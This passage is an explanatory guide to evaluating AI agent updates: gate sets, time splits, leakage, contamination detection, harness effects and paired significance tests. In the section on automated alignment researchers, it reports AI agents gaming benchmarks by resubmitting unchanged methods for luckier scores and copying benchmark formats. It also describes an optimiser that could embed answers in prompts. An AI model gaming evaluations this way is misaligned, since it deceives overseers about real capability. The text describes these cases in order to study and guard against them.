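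Training on a wider variety of environments seems to help models generalise. *RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Larger collections consistently gave better results on the held-out environments. A single environment could generate unlimited training data, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the improvement. The number of environments matters for the gate set too, because 10,000 tasks from one generator still cover only one environment.

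### Splitting by time

A time-based split trains on everything up to a certain date and tests on what came later. This resembles deployment, where the agent can learn only from the past. It also protects against memorisation of published answers, since a model can't have trained on a problem nobody had written yet. This protection depends on when the content first appeared, because a programming problem published in July may be a copy of a puzzle from 2019.

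Lower scores on newer tasks don't prove that the model memorised the older ones. Suppose a coding model's training data end in March, and it solves 60% of the problems published before then but 45% of those published afterwards. It may have memorised some of the older problems, or the newer ones may simply be harder. An older model whose training data end before either period can help separate these explanations. If it falls from 50% to 40%, difficulty plausibly accounts for 10 of the candidate's 15 lost points, leaving

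(60 − 45) − (50 − 40) = 5 points

for memorisation and anything else specific to the candidate. This assumes that the harder problems cost both models the same number of points, which may well be false if one model is much stronger.

Promotion tests avoid some of this problem because both policies attempt the same tasks. But the policies' training data may end on different dates. If the incumbent learned from conversations up to January and the candidate from conversations up to June, a task from March is new only to the incumbent. This could favour the candidate even if it is no better on future conversations. The gate set should contain only tasks from after both dates.

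The information available during the test has to match the date too. Suppose the retailer replays an April conversation about a late parcel but connects the agent to today's order database, which lists the parcel as lost. The agent may give a correct answer that nobody could have known in April. The song-recognition developer in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* therefore limits chronological tests to information that existed at the time of the prediction. For an agent with tools, this means saving old database records and web pages as well as the old questions.

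With a time split, the test data may cover only a few weeks, and three weeks of September conversations won't show how the agent handles Christmas returns. Many of the customers in the test data will also appear in the older data, so a retailer that wants to make a claim about new customers in the future has to split by both customer and date, which leaves fewer usable conversations.

### How held-out results get back into development

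Even a correct split can fail after the first test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, use "leakage" for errors that create a spurious relationship in the data, which usually inflates a model's measured performance. They found 20 papers, from 17 scientific fields, that documented errors affecting 329 papers. All 20 described leakage, and six described more than one type. Their sample was not representative, so it shows that the problem is widespread but not what share of research has it.

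The most obvious leaks are copies of held-out cases and cases from the same customer or repository. Searching for overlap can find many of them. Numbers calculated from held-out cases are easier to overlook. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* sets the rule that anything derived from data has the same role as those data. For example, if a team includes test recordings when it calculates the average loudness used to adjust every recording, the adjustment contains information about the test recordings.

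Thresholds are a common case. Suppose the retailer's agent hands a conversation to a person whenever its confidence falls below some level. The developers try 20 levels on the gate set, choose the one with the highest pass rate and report that rate. Although no gate conversation entered the training data, they have used the gate set to choose part of the policy. They should have picked the threshold on the development set, then tested the finished policy once on the gate set.

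Features and rankings also carry information from the gate set into later versions. A developer might learn from the gate set that the agent confuses exchanges with refunds, and add a field to the order-lookup tool that distinguishes them. This may be a real improvement, but the same gate set can't independently confirm it. Or a team might rank five candidates by gate score and build next month's update on the winner. The ranking then influences every version descended from that candidate, even if nobody kept the scores. An AI agent that reads the gate report and proposes the next change carries information back just as a developer would.

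Dropping tasks after seeing that the candidate fails them changes what the score measures, and so does rewriting a marking rule. Some tasks are faulty, though, so a team needs a way to remove them. One reasonable approach is to have someone who doesn't know which policy passed decide whether a task is faulty, and then apply that decision to both policies.

Checks that appear independent may share the same leak. The song-recognition developer's check compared a recorded value with a freshly calculated one, and the two matched only because both came from the same contaminated calculation. The project eventually deleted 1,120 derived files, including some from a separate mistake in how the software defined a musical jam.

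The second mistake was that the software treated a song as a jam after 90 seconds, even when the band was still playing the composed part. A perfect data split would not have prevented this mistake or the faulty ratings discussed earlier.

According to *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, looking at a held-out result compromises the data only for the claim that the result influenced and for later versions that inherit the choice. The retailer can still use an opened refund conversation for training or regression tests, or to answer an unrelated question, but can't count it as unseen evidence about the agent it helped to shape. Copying the data to a new folder or asking another developer to rerun the test doesn't change this.

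### Who writes, stores and runs the gate set

These rules are hard to follow if the developers have the gate set on their own computers. Custody of the gate set means deciding who can write, read and run it. The people who write the tasks need to know what the agent is supposed to do, but they shouldn't choose tasks based on where the candidate succeeds or fails. A gate set made from the candidate's known failures would be unfairly hard on it. One made from the incumbent's failures would favor the candidate, because any different policy will tend to look better on those tasks.

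A separate keeper should store the tasks and answers, preferably with software permissions that stop the developers and any automated optimiser from reading them. The keeper then runs both policies and returns only as much information as the decision requires. SEAL's accept-or-reject reply, discussed above, is close to the minimum. Developers who want to see the failures can study similar ones in the development set. If they have to see the gate tasks, the keeper should move those tasks to the development set and replace them with new ones.

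Before the test, the team should finalize the candidate, the scoring rules and the promotion threshold. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* describes freezing the plan and a digital fingerprint of the candidate, hiding the answers until scoring, and keeping a permanent record of which version saw the results. A developer working alone can do most of this. The record can't prove that a result is uncontaminated, but others can use it to check which tasks were still unseen and whether a result influenced a later version.

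A gate set has no obvious refresh schedule. A team that tests one candidate a year may need a refresh because the business has changed, while a team that runs an automated search may exhaust a set in days. It makes sense to refresh after a known leak, after developers have used detailed results, or when the intended tasks change. Even without these events, repeated use can wear out a set.

The incumbent should also be tested on the new tasks. If it scored 70% on the old gate set and the candidate scores 73% on the new one, the new tasks may just be easier. Retired tasks can go into the development set or the regression suite. Some can also be kept sealed to check whether the difficulty has changed, but they need to be guarded as closely as the new ones.

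### Evaluations for automated alignment researchers

Automated research makes it more important to control access to the held-out data, because an agent can try hundreds of changes against the same scores. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied AI agents that look for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of language models. It covered ten kinds of failure, including lying under pressure and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on a small model.

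The main experiments used three layers of safety evaluation.

| Evaluation | What the agents received | How the researchers used it | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five scored benchmarks per failure | Names, descriptions and scores, but no test questions | To guide the search | Development set |
| One held-out benchmark per failure | No questions or scores | To choose among the leading methods for further tests | Gate set |
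| Petri, in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour | No feedback during the search | To judge the chosen method | Audit set |

The agents tried to raise a combined score. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

and took the geometric mean across the scored benchmarks. A method that failed to improve even one of them received zero overall. This discouraged the agents from fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

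The held-out benchmark tested the same underlying failure in a different setting. For power-seeking, it used text games that weren't in the scored set. For prompt injection, where a model follows instructions planted in its data, it used an agent with tools instead. For jailbreaks, where a model complies with disguised harmful requests, it used new attacks and a different grader. These changes roughly correspond to splits by environment and by source of feedback.

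A separate user account held the test data, and the agents' account had no permission to read it. Chen and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the agents knew the held-out benchmark existed. The main text says the agents' instructions never mentioned it, while the appendix describes a note saying that their methods would be retested on an unseen benchmark. The note probably made little difference, since it didn't identify the benchmark.

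For each of the ten failures, the method that scored highest on the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues hadn't used held-out scores to pick these methods, so selection did not inflate this result. But they did use those scores to decide which leading methods to test with Petri and on larger models, and they acknowledge that this made the benchmark a validation set, with Petri as the final test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison.

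A further experiment shows why hiding the questions wasn't enough. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single scored benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on questions from that benchmark that the agents had never seen. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. An item-level split would have made the method look like a success, but its gains were specific to one benchmark. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different single benchmark, got similar results.

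Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in 10 it built training data that copied a benchmark's format. File permissions don't prevent either of these, and the agents could also search the web, where the benchmark questions were public. Chen and colleagues therefore had another AI model read the code and reject methods that used benchmark data. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, though the count excludes any cheating that went undetected.

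The check on general ability was much looser than the safety tests. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score on a capability benchmark lay entirely below the original model's, so at the sample sizes used, a method could lose roughly 11 points and still pass. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say that passing the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

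In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri scores were used to make the improvements, the 65% is a development score rather than a held-out one.

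## How can contamination be found, and how much does it change the result?

The retailer has now run both customer-service agents on the 1,060 gate tasks. Only the candidate passed 90 of them, and only the incumbent passed 41. The candidate's gain is (90 − 41) / 1,060, or 4.6 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from tasks that were in the candidate's training data. A careful split makes this less likely, but copies, paraphrases and code edits of held-out tasks can still end up there.

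The team can search the data, prompts and code that went into the update, or it can test whether the policy behaves as if it had seen the tasks. Searching is more reliable, but a team usually has only the data for its own update, not the text that the base model's developer used for pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

### Searching the data

The simplest check is to search the training data for word-for-word copies of the gate tasks. This takes minutes, but it misses any copy in which even one word has changed. Teams therefore compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and calculate what share of a gate task's n-grams also occur in a training item.

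Suppose a gate task begins "I was charged twice for the same order last week", which contains six five-word sequences. A training conversation includes "Hello, I was charged twice for the same order on Monday", which contains four of the six, so the overlap is 67% and somebody should look at it. Another training conversation begins "My card shows two payments for one purchase". Its overlap is zero, yet it could be an email from the same customer about the same charge, and the reply would reveal the answer.

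A smaller n catches more edited copies but produces more false matches. With n = 2, the phrase "for the" would link the task to thousands of unrelated conversations. It helps to remove greetings and standard text before matching, and to replace names and order numbers with placeholders.

Embedding search can find paraphrases and translations. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For every gate task, the team could retrieve the 20 nearest training items and have a person or a language model read them. The search would probably match the two double-charge messages.

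A training item can resemble a test item without being a leak. Hundreds of customers complain about double charges, and the retailer wants the candidate to learn from those complaints. The reviewer has to decide whether the training item reveals more about the test task than the split allows. If the retailer wants to make a claim about new customers, an earlier conversation with the same customer is a leak, but a similar complaint from someone else is not.

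A canary string is a long random string that the keeper of the gate set puts in each of its files. If the string turns up in the training data, at least one of those files is probably there too. If the team can't search the training data, it can give the model the first half of the string and see whether it produces the rest, which would be practically impossible by chance. Canaries only detect copies that include the string, so they miss a task that a developer pastes into a chat window without it.

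Data lineage is a record of where each item came from and what people or programs made from it. If every training item and gate task carries the identifier of its original conversation, the team can find conversations that appear in both, even when the wording differs. The record should also cover derived material, such as artificial conversations that a language model wrote from real ones, or a reward model trained on the ratings.

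Suppose the lineage records show that 60 of the retailer's gate tasks came from conversations whose ratings were also in the candidate's training feedback. The n-gram search missed most of them because the task writers had reworded the customers' messages.

### Leaks through prompts and agent code

An update can contain answers even if it doesn't change the model's weights. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves an agent by rewriting its prompts, tools, code and instructions for particular jobs. To diagnose a failure, the system also runs the agent with the correct answer supplied and compares the two attempts. The optimiser therefore has access to the failed questions and their answers, and could easily raise the agent's score by copying them into the agent's instructions.

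A separate gate agent checks each edit for contamination before the system tests it. A language model compares each edited file with the failed training questions and scores the file from 0 to 1 on how directly it embeds the questions and answers. The system rejects the edit if any file scores above 0.8 or adds more than five worked examples. The optimiser receives the reason and can revise the edit up to three times.

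On held-out questions about cloud networks, the full system reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 80.1% without the leak check and the limit on examples. This suggests that shortcuts harm performance on new questions. But Jiang and colleagues removed both checks together, so it isn't clear how much of the 6.8-point difference came from catching leaks.

A promotion decision also requires the keeper to compare the edit with the gate set. The keeper should not send detailed reasons back to the optimiser, because telling it that a file "contains the answer about order 1182" would reveal that order 1182 is in the gate set. The keeper should also search the agent's tool logs, because an agent with web access can look up a public task during the test.

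### Testing for memorised tasks

When the training data are unavailable, the policy's behaviour may still hint at whether it was trained on a particular text. Membership inference methods look for such hints, and many of them use the probability that a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining makes the training text more probable, so unusually high probabilities suggest that the model was trained on the text.

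Perplexity summarises these probabilities across all the tokens. Its weakness is that common phrases are probable whether or not the model has seen that particular text. Min-K% instead averages the log probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens. Unseen text usually contains some improbable tokens, such as those in an unusual surname, and memorised text should contain fewer.

For example, if K is 20, only the two least likely tokens count in a ten-token passage. A passage where those tokens have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 scores about −5.8. One where they have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 scores about −1.4, so it is more likely to have been in the training data. The cut-off has to be set using comparable text that the model hasn't seen, because a very predictable passage scores highly even if it wasn't in the training data.

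Asking the model to complete a truncated question gives evidence that is easier to interpret. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B the first 60% of mathematics problems and counted how often each model reproduced the remaining 40% exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
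| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Mathematical skill seems unlikely to explain Qwen's result, since much of each question was missing. Qwen's failure on the newer benchmarks is also consistent with exposure to the older ones.

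The test needs a control because models can sometimes guess short endings. When Wu and colleagues supplied 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, both models completed 5% of the problems exactly. The test also detects only memory of the wording, so it could miss contamination in an agent that has learned which refund to approve but can't recite the customer's complaint.

The team can also check for contamination by writing new tasks that match the old ones in content and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this with GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on the GSM8K benchmark. Several models did worse on the new problems, although the strongest models of the time showed little difference. As with tasks split by date, a lower score may only mean that the new tasks are harder, so the team should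 compare the candidate's drop with the incumbent's.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to detect

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on a particular reply and makes each token of that reply more probable. Reinforcement learning trains it on replies it wrote itself, which doesn't directly make the question or a reference answer more probable. A model can therefore practise a gate task many times without the task's wording becoming any more probable.

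Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, propose a test called Self-Critique, which looks for a different trace. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of solutions a model produces, and they expected this narrowing to be stronger on tasks it had trained on. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question, always choosing the most probable next token.
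2. The tester shows the model its own answer and asks for a solution that follows a different line of reasoning.
3. The tester compares the model's uncertainty over the course of the two answers.

The measure of uncertainty at each token is the entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. This gives one list of entropies for each answer, E₁ and E₂. With L₁ and L₂ as the answers' lengths, the contamination score is

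cos(E₁, E₂) × min(L₁, L₂) / max(L₁, L₂).

The cosine is close to 1 when uncertainty rises and falls at the same places, and the second factor lowers the score when the lengths differ. A high score means the model probably stayed on the same path despite being asked to leave it.

Tao and colleagues trained models with known test items mixed into the training data, then tested how well detection methods could tell those items from ones they had left out. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen trained item scores higher than a randomly chosen untrained one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. Perplexity, Min-K% and its variant Min-K%++ averaged between 0.42 and 0.53.

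Self-Critique did better than chance, but not by enough to identify individual items reliably. The main tests used only 30 or 100 items each. On one set of 100 logic problems, the AUC was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.76. Tao and colleagues did not report how many trained items Self-Critique catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, which a team would need to know before deleting tasks.

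Exposure to test items in pretraining can also make it harder to detect exposure during reinforcement learning. When Tao and colleagues added half of the GSM8K test set to a small model's training, Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.59. On the 10% of items with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure, the AUC was 0.88. In another experiment, on human preference data, which are more like the retailer's ratings, the AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 across four training methods.

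*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for signs of contamination in the model's internal activations. Its method, Layer-wise Representation Analysis, blanks out important information in a question and records how far the activations move, and whether they move in the same direction as for similar questions. It also rewords the blanked question and records how much the activations vary. It compares these signals with a reference set of clean items, then averages them over all layers. Items the model had trained on tended to show larger shifts when information was removed and less variation under rewording.

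The LaRA paper tested its method on three publicly released models, with 30 training and 30 unseen problems for each, and retested the older methods. Detection rates in this table are the share of trained items caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Model | LaRA: AUC | LaRA: detection rate | Self-Critique: AUC | Self-Critique: detection rate | Perplexity: AUC | Perplexity: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
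| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.63 | 19% | 0.70 | 27% | 0.68 | 23% |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 46% | 0.44 | 0% | 0.73 | 13% |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.54 | 4% | 0.42 | 3% | 0.49 | 7% |

No method worked well on all three models. LaRA was clearly best on LIMR but worse than both alternatives on Eurus, and on Olmo its detection rate was below its false-alarm rate. The detection rates are rough because, with only 30 unseen items, each false alarm adds 3.3 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

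The trained problems came from each model's own training set, while the unseen problems all came from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, so a detector could score above chance by picking up differences in style or difficulty. This might be why perplexity did better here on two models than in Tao and colleagues' experiments, which drew trained and untrained items from the same benchmarks.

Even LaRA's best result would be a poor guide to which tasks to remove from the retailer's gate set. If 60 of the 1,060 tasks had leaked, a detector with a 46% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would find about 28 of them and miss 32. It would also flag 50 of the 1,000 clean tasks, so nearly two thirds of the flagged tasks would be clean.

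Deleting all the flagged tasks could also hide real improvements in the candidate, since a policy may give the same solution twice because it has mastered a simple type of refund. These detectors are more useful for deciding which tasks a person should review first. LaRA also needs the model's internal activations, which companies that sell access to a closed model don't usually provide.

### The dispute over Qwen2.5

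Contamination can make useless feedback look valuable. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports a resulting gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

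Wu and colleagues attributed the effect to contamination. They wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which the model could not have seen before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

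Their explanation depends on clipping, a part of the training method that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. A token at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the upper limit never restricts it. Random updates may therefore favour tokens that already have a high probability, which on MATH-500 could be memorised answers.

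Wu and colleagues also found a more ordinary cause for much of the apparent gain from training. The untrained Qwen model did much worse with its official chat format than without it, and much of the gain only brought the model back to the score it could already get without that format. A team should therefore test the incumbent in the format that suits it best before crediting an update with an improvement.

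*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination account by examining problems that Qwen got wrong before training on random rewards and right afterwards. Training made the model better at completing truncated versions of these problems from MATH-500, but not from LiveMathBench. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern of contamination, while Llama and OLMo models showed no memorisation effect.

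Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree that contamination is the whole explanation. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful. They suggest that stronger models benefit because they make fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce. Their experiments mainly used MATH-500, though, so they are weaker evidence about clean problems.

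*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using artificially generated problems. It compares two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after its developers had begun adding curated, task-focused data. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9.

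The answers and rewards were identical, so their quality can't explain the difference between the two versions. Something about the later model made it respond better to the same training. But the results varied greatly between runs. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later model gained only 4.5 points on average, but one run took it from 13.5% to 80%, so reporting only the best run would be very misleading.

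In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contained no answers, so it probably triggered mathematical habits the model already had.

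A model can't have memorized newly generated problems, but it may still be familiar with the type, because the task-focused data could have included many problems with the same structure. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500. It is less clear that this exposure explains all the gains from random rewards, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

The retailer could use this method to train a second candidate as a control, on the same conversations but with the ratings shuffled. If the control gains as much on the gate set as the first candidate, the ratings probably contributed little to the gain. That alone isn't a reason to reject the first candidate, because if the tasks are uncontaminated and the improvement is real, customers benefit whatever caused it.

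### Leaked tasks and broken tests

A benchmark can be contaminated and also have faulty tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks in which a model has to repair real software. OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026, which Epoch AI summarises in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

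The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that models tended to fail. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. An audit of failures would also miss tests that are too lenient, since models usually pass those.

Exposure usually raises a score, while a test that rejects correct solutions lowers it. Such a test can also increase the advantage that exposure gives. For example, a test might accept a repair only if it uses a function name that the task never mentions. A policy that solves the problem independently will probably fail, but one that has memorized the original repair will use the name and pass. Correcting the test would remove the extra advantage but not the exposure, so the team would still need a new task.

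### Removing the leaked tasks

The effect of contamination on a promotion decision depends on which policy was exposed. If the incumbent and the candidate share a base model that memorised some public tasks, both may pass them. Suppose both pass 100 of 1,000 tasks for this reason, and the candidate's pass rate is 3 percentage points higher on the other 900. The measured gain is then 2.7 points, so the shared exposure makes the improvement look slightly smaller.

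Shared exposure to test tasks doesn't always cancel out when two models are compared. Qwen2.5 had been exposed to MATH-500 before it was trained on random rewards, yet its score still rose after that training. If Wu and colleagues are right, the update made the memorised answers easier to retrieve. A team that ignores contamination because both models have seen the tasks could promote a candidate that is only better at recalling their answers.

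Test material that the update adds to training can help only the candidate, so its full effect appears in the difference between the two scores. The retailer's 60 leaked tasks are an example, because their conversations were in the candidate's training feedback but not the incumbent's.

| Tasks | Number | Only the candidate passes | Only the incumbent passes | Candidate's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
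| Full gate set | 1,060 | 90 | 41 | 4.6 points |
| Leaked tasks | 60 | 26 | 1 | 41.7 points |
| Remaining tasks | 1,000 | 64 | 40 | 2.4 points |

The leaked tasks are less than 6% of the gate set but account for 25 of the candidate's 49 net wins. Without them, the gain falls by almost half, to 2.4 points. This is a better estimate of how much the candidate improved, though the retailer still has to check whether chance could explain it.

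The retailer should remove all 60 leaked tasks, whichever policy passed them. If it removed only the candidate's 26 wins, the remaining 1,034 tasks would contain 64 wins and 41 losses, a gain of 2.2 points. This would be unfair to the candidate, because the one leaked task it lost would still count. As with faulty tasks, whoever decides which tasks have leaked shouldn't know the results.

Deleting tasks can also change what the gate set measures. If most of the leaked tasks concerned refunds, the remaining 1,000 include too few refund tasks. The candidate may have learned something useful about refunds, in which case some of the 26 wins were real. Writing 60 new refund tasks would help with both problems. If the candidate wins 7 of these and loses 4, the gain on the restored set of 1,060 is (71 − 44) / 1,060, or 2.5 points.

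### Why a clean check does not prove absence

A search can only find the kinds of leak it is designed to detect. Suppose the retailer's lineage records are incomplete and another 60 tasks leaked in the same way, with another 26 wins and 1 loss. Removing them would leave 940 clean tasks with 38 wins and 39 losses, and the candidate's entire gain would disappear.

The team can plant leaks to estimate how many its search misses. Someone rewords 50 gate tasks, hides them in a copy of the training data that won't be used for training, and runs the usual search on that copy. If the search finds 40 of them, it catches about 80% of such leaks. The 60 leaks it found in the real data would then suggest a total of 75, with 15 still in the gate set. If those 15 favoured the candidate as strongly as the others, the gain on clean tasks would be about 1.8 points rather than 2.4. This estimate covers only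 the kinds of rewording the team planted.

Checking a random sample by hand can also miss leaks. If a reviewer carefully examines 100 of the 1,060 tasks and finds no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 32 tasks, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no leaks about 5% of the time. If the candidate had the same advantage on those 32 tasks as on the known leaks, they would add about 1.3 points to its measured gain.

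The retailer's own records don't show what data a supplier used to pretrain the base model. The retailer can avoid this problem with a time-based split, by writing new gate tasks from conversations that took place after it fixed the final version of the candidate.

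## How large must an improvement be before it counts as real?

On the 1,000 tasks left after the retailer removes the leaked ones, the candidate has 64 wins and 40 losses, so it passes 724 and the incumbent passes 700. That lead could still be due to luck. We assume the team settled on this candidate before anyone opened the gate set and tests no other.

### The same test for both policies

The team should test both policies on the same tasks, with the same tools, time limits and scoring. If it tests the incumbent on Monday and the candidate on Friday, after engineers have sped up the order database, the candidate may pass more tasks because fewer lookups time out. Alternating between the two policies avoids this. Graders shouldn't know which policy produced each conversation.

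A simulated customer also adds randomness. Reusing a seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, gives both policies a customer with the same order and complaint. The conversations can still diverge because the customer responds to what the agent writes. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits its own weights to do better at household tasks in a text world, and paired attempts by task and seed. With 48 new seeds for each held-out task, the edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the unedited one 41.6%.

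The software around a model can affect its score more than an update does. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The tests used two different harnesses (the software that connects the model to the games). In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

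The headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but there is still a gap between the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

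According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of 92.1 points. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The model's own improvement in that harness was therefore 54.9 points, which is still very large.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows the same effect with the model unchanged. Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it uses the same settings in its own products.

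The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI compared this 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's official score was 7.8%, so that comparison changed the tasks as well as the software. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as they and their cost are clearly reported, but he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark.

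An agent's harness is part of its policy, so if the retailer plans to release new weights and new memory code together, it should test them together. To find out whether the new weights helped, it has to run the old and new weights with the same code.

Settings can even reverse the result. Verma describes a trained model with 14 billion parameters that beat its untrained version by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable next token. With both in thinking mode, the trained model lost by 23.6 points. The retailer should therefore test both policies in the mode its customers will use.

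### From 24 extra passes to an interval

Let d be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on one task. It is 1 for 64 tasks, −1 for 40 and 0 for the other 896, so its average is 0.024, or 2.4 points. Since d² is 1 whenever the policies disagree and 0 otherwise, the variance of d is

Var(d) = 104/1,000 − 0.024² = 0.1034.

The standard error describes how much the average would typically vary from one sample of 1,000 tasks to another:

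SE = √(0.1034 / 1,000) = 0.0102, or 1.02 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 2.4 ± 2.0 points, or about 0.4 to 4.4. If the team repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gain.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. The unpaired version uses only the two pass rates:

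SE = √(0.700 × 0.300 / 1,000 + 0.724 × 0.276 / 1,000) = 0.0202.

The unpaired interval is about −1.6 to 6.4 points, which is twice as wide as the paired one and includes zero. It would be the right interval if each policy had been tested on its own random sample of tasks, because one sample might have been easier. Here both policies were tested on the same tasks, and their results have a correlation of about 0.75, so pairing removes about three quarters of the variance. Miller expects pairing to reduce the variance somewhat even when the two models are unrelated.

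The sign test is another way to use the pairs. It ignores the 896 tasks on which the policies agree. If the two policies were equally good, each of the other 104 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin toss. The chance of at least 64 heads in 104 tosses is

p = Σ C(104, k) / 2¹⁰⁴, summed from k = 64 to 104,

which is about 0.012. This is a one-sided test, suitable for a team that will promote the candidate only if it is better. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large leads for the incumbent, gives about 0.024.

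The q in the earlier rule for weighing costs is the probability that the candidate is no better. It depends on how often updates of this kind work as well as on the test result, so it is not the same as the p-value of 0.012. A sceptical team might reasonably want more evidence than a team whose last ten updates all helped.

### How many tasks are enough

A team can calculate how many tasks it needs before it writes them. Let δ be the smallest gain it wants to be able to detect and D the share of tasks on which it expects the policies to disagree. The approximate number of tasks is

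n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (D − δ²) / δ².

Here z₁ sets the false-alarm rate and z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a true gain of δ. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, they are 1.645 and 0.84. With δ = 0.02 and the retailer's disagreement rate of 10.4%, this gives

n = 6.18 × 0.1036 / 0.0004, or about 1,600 tasks.

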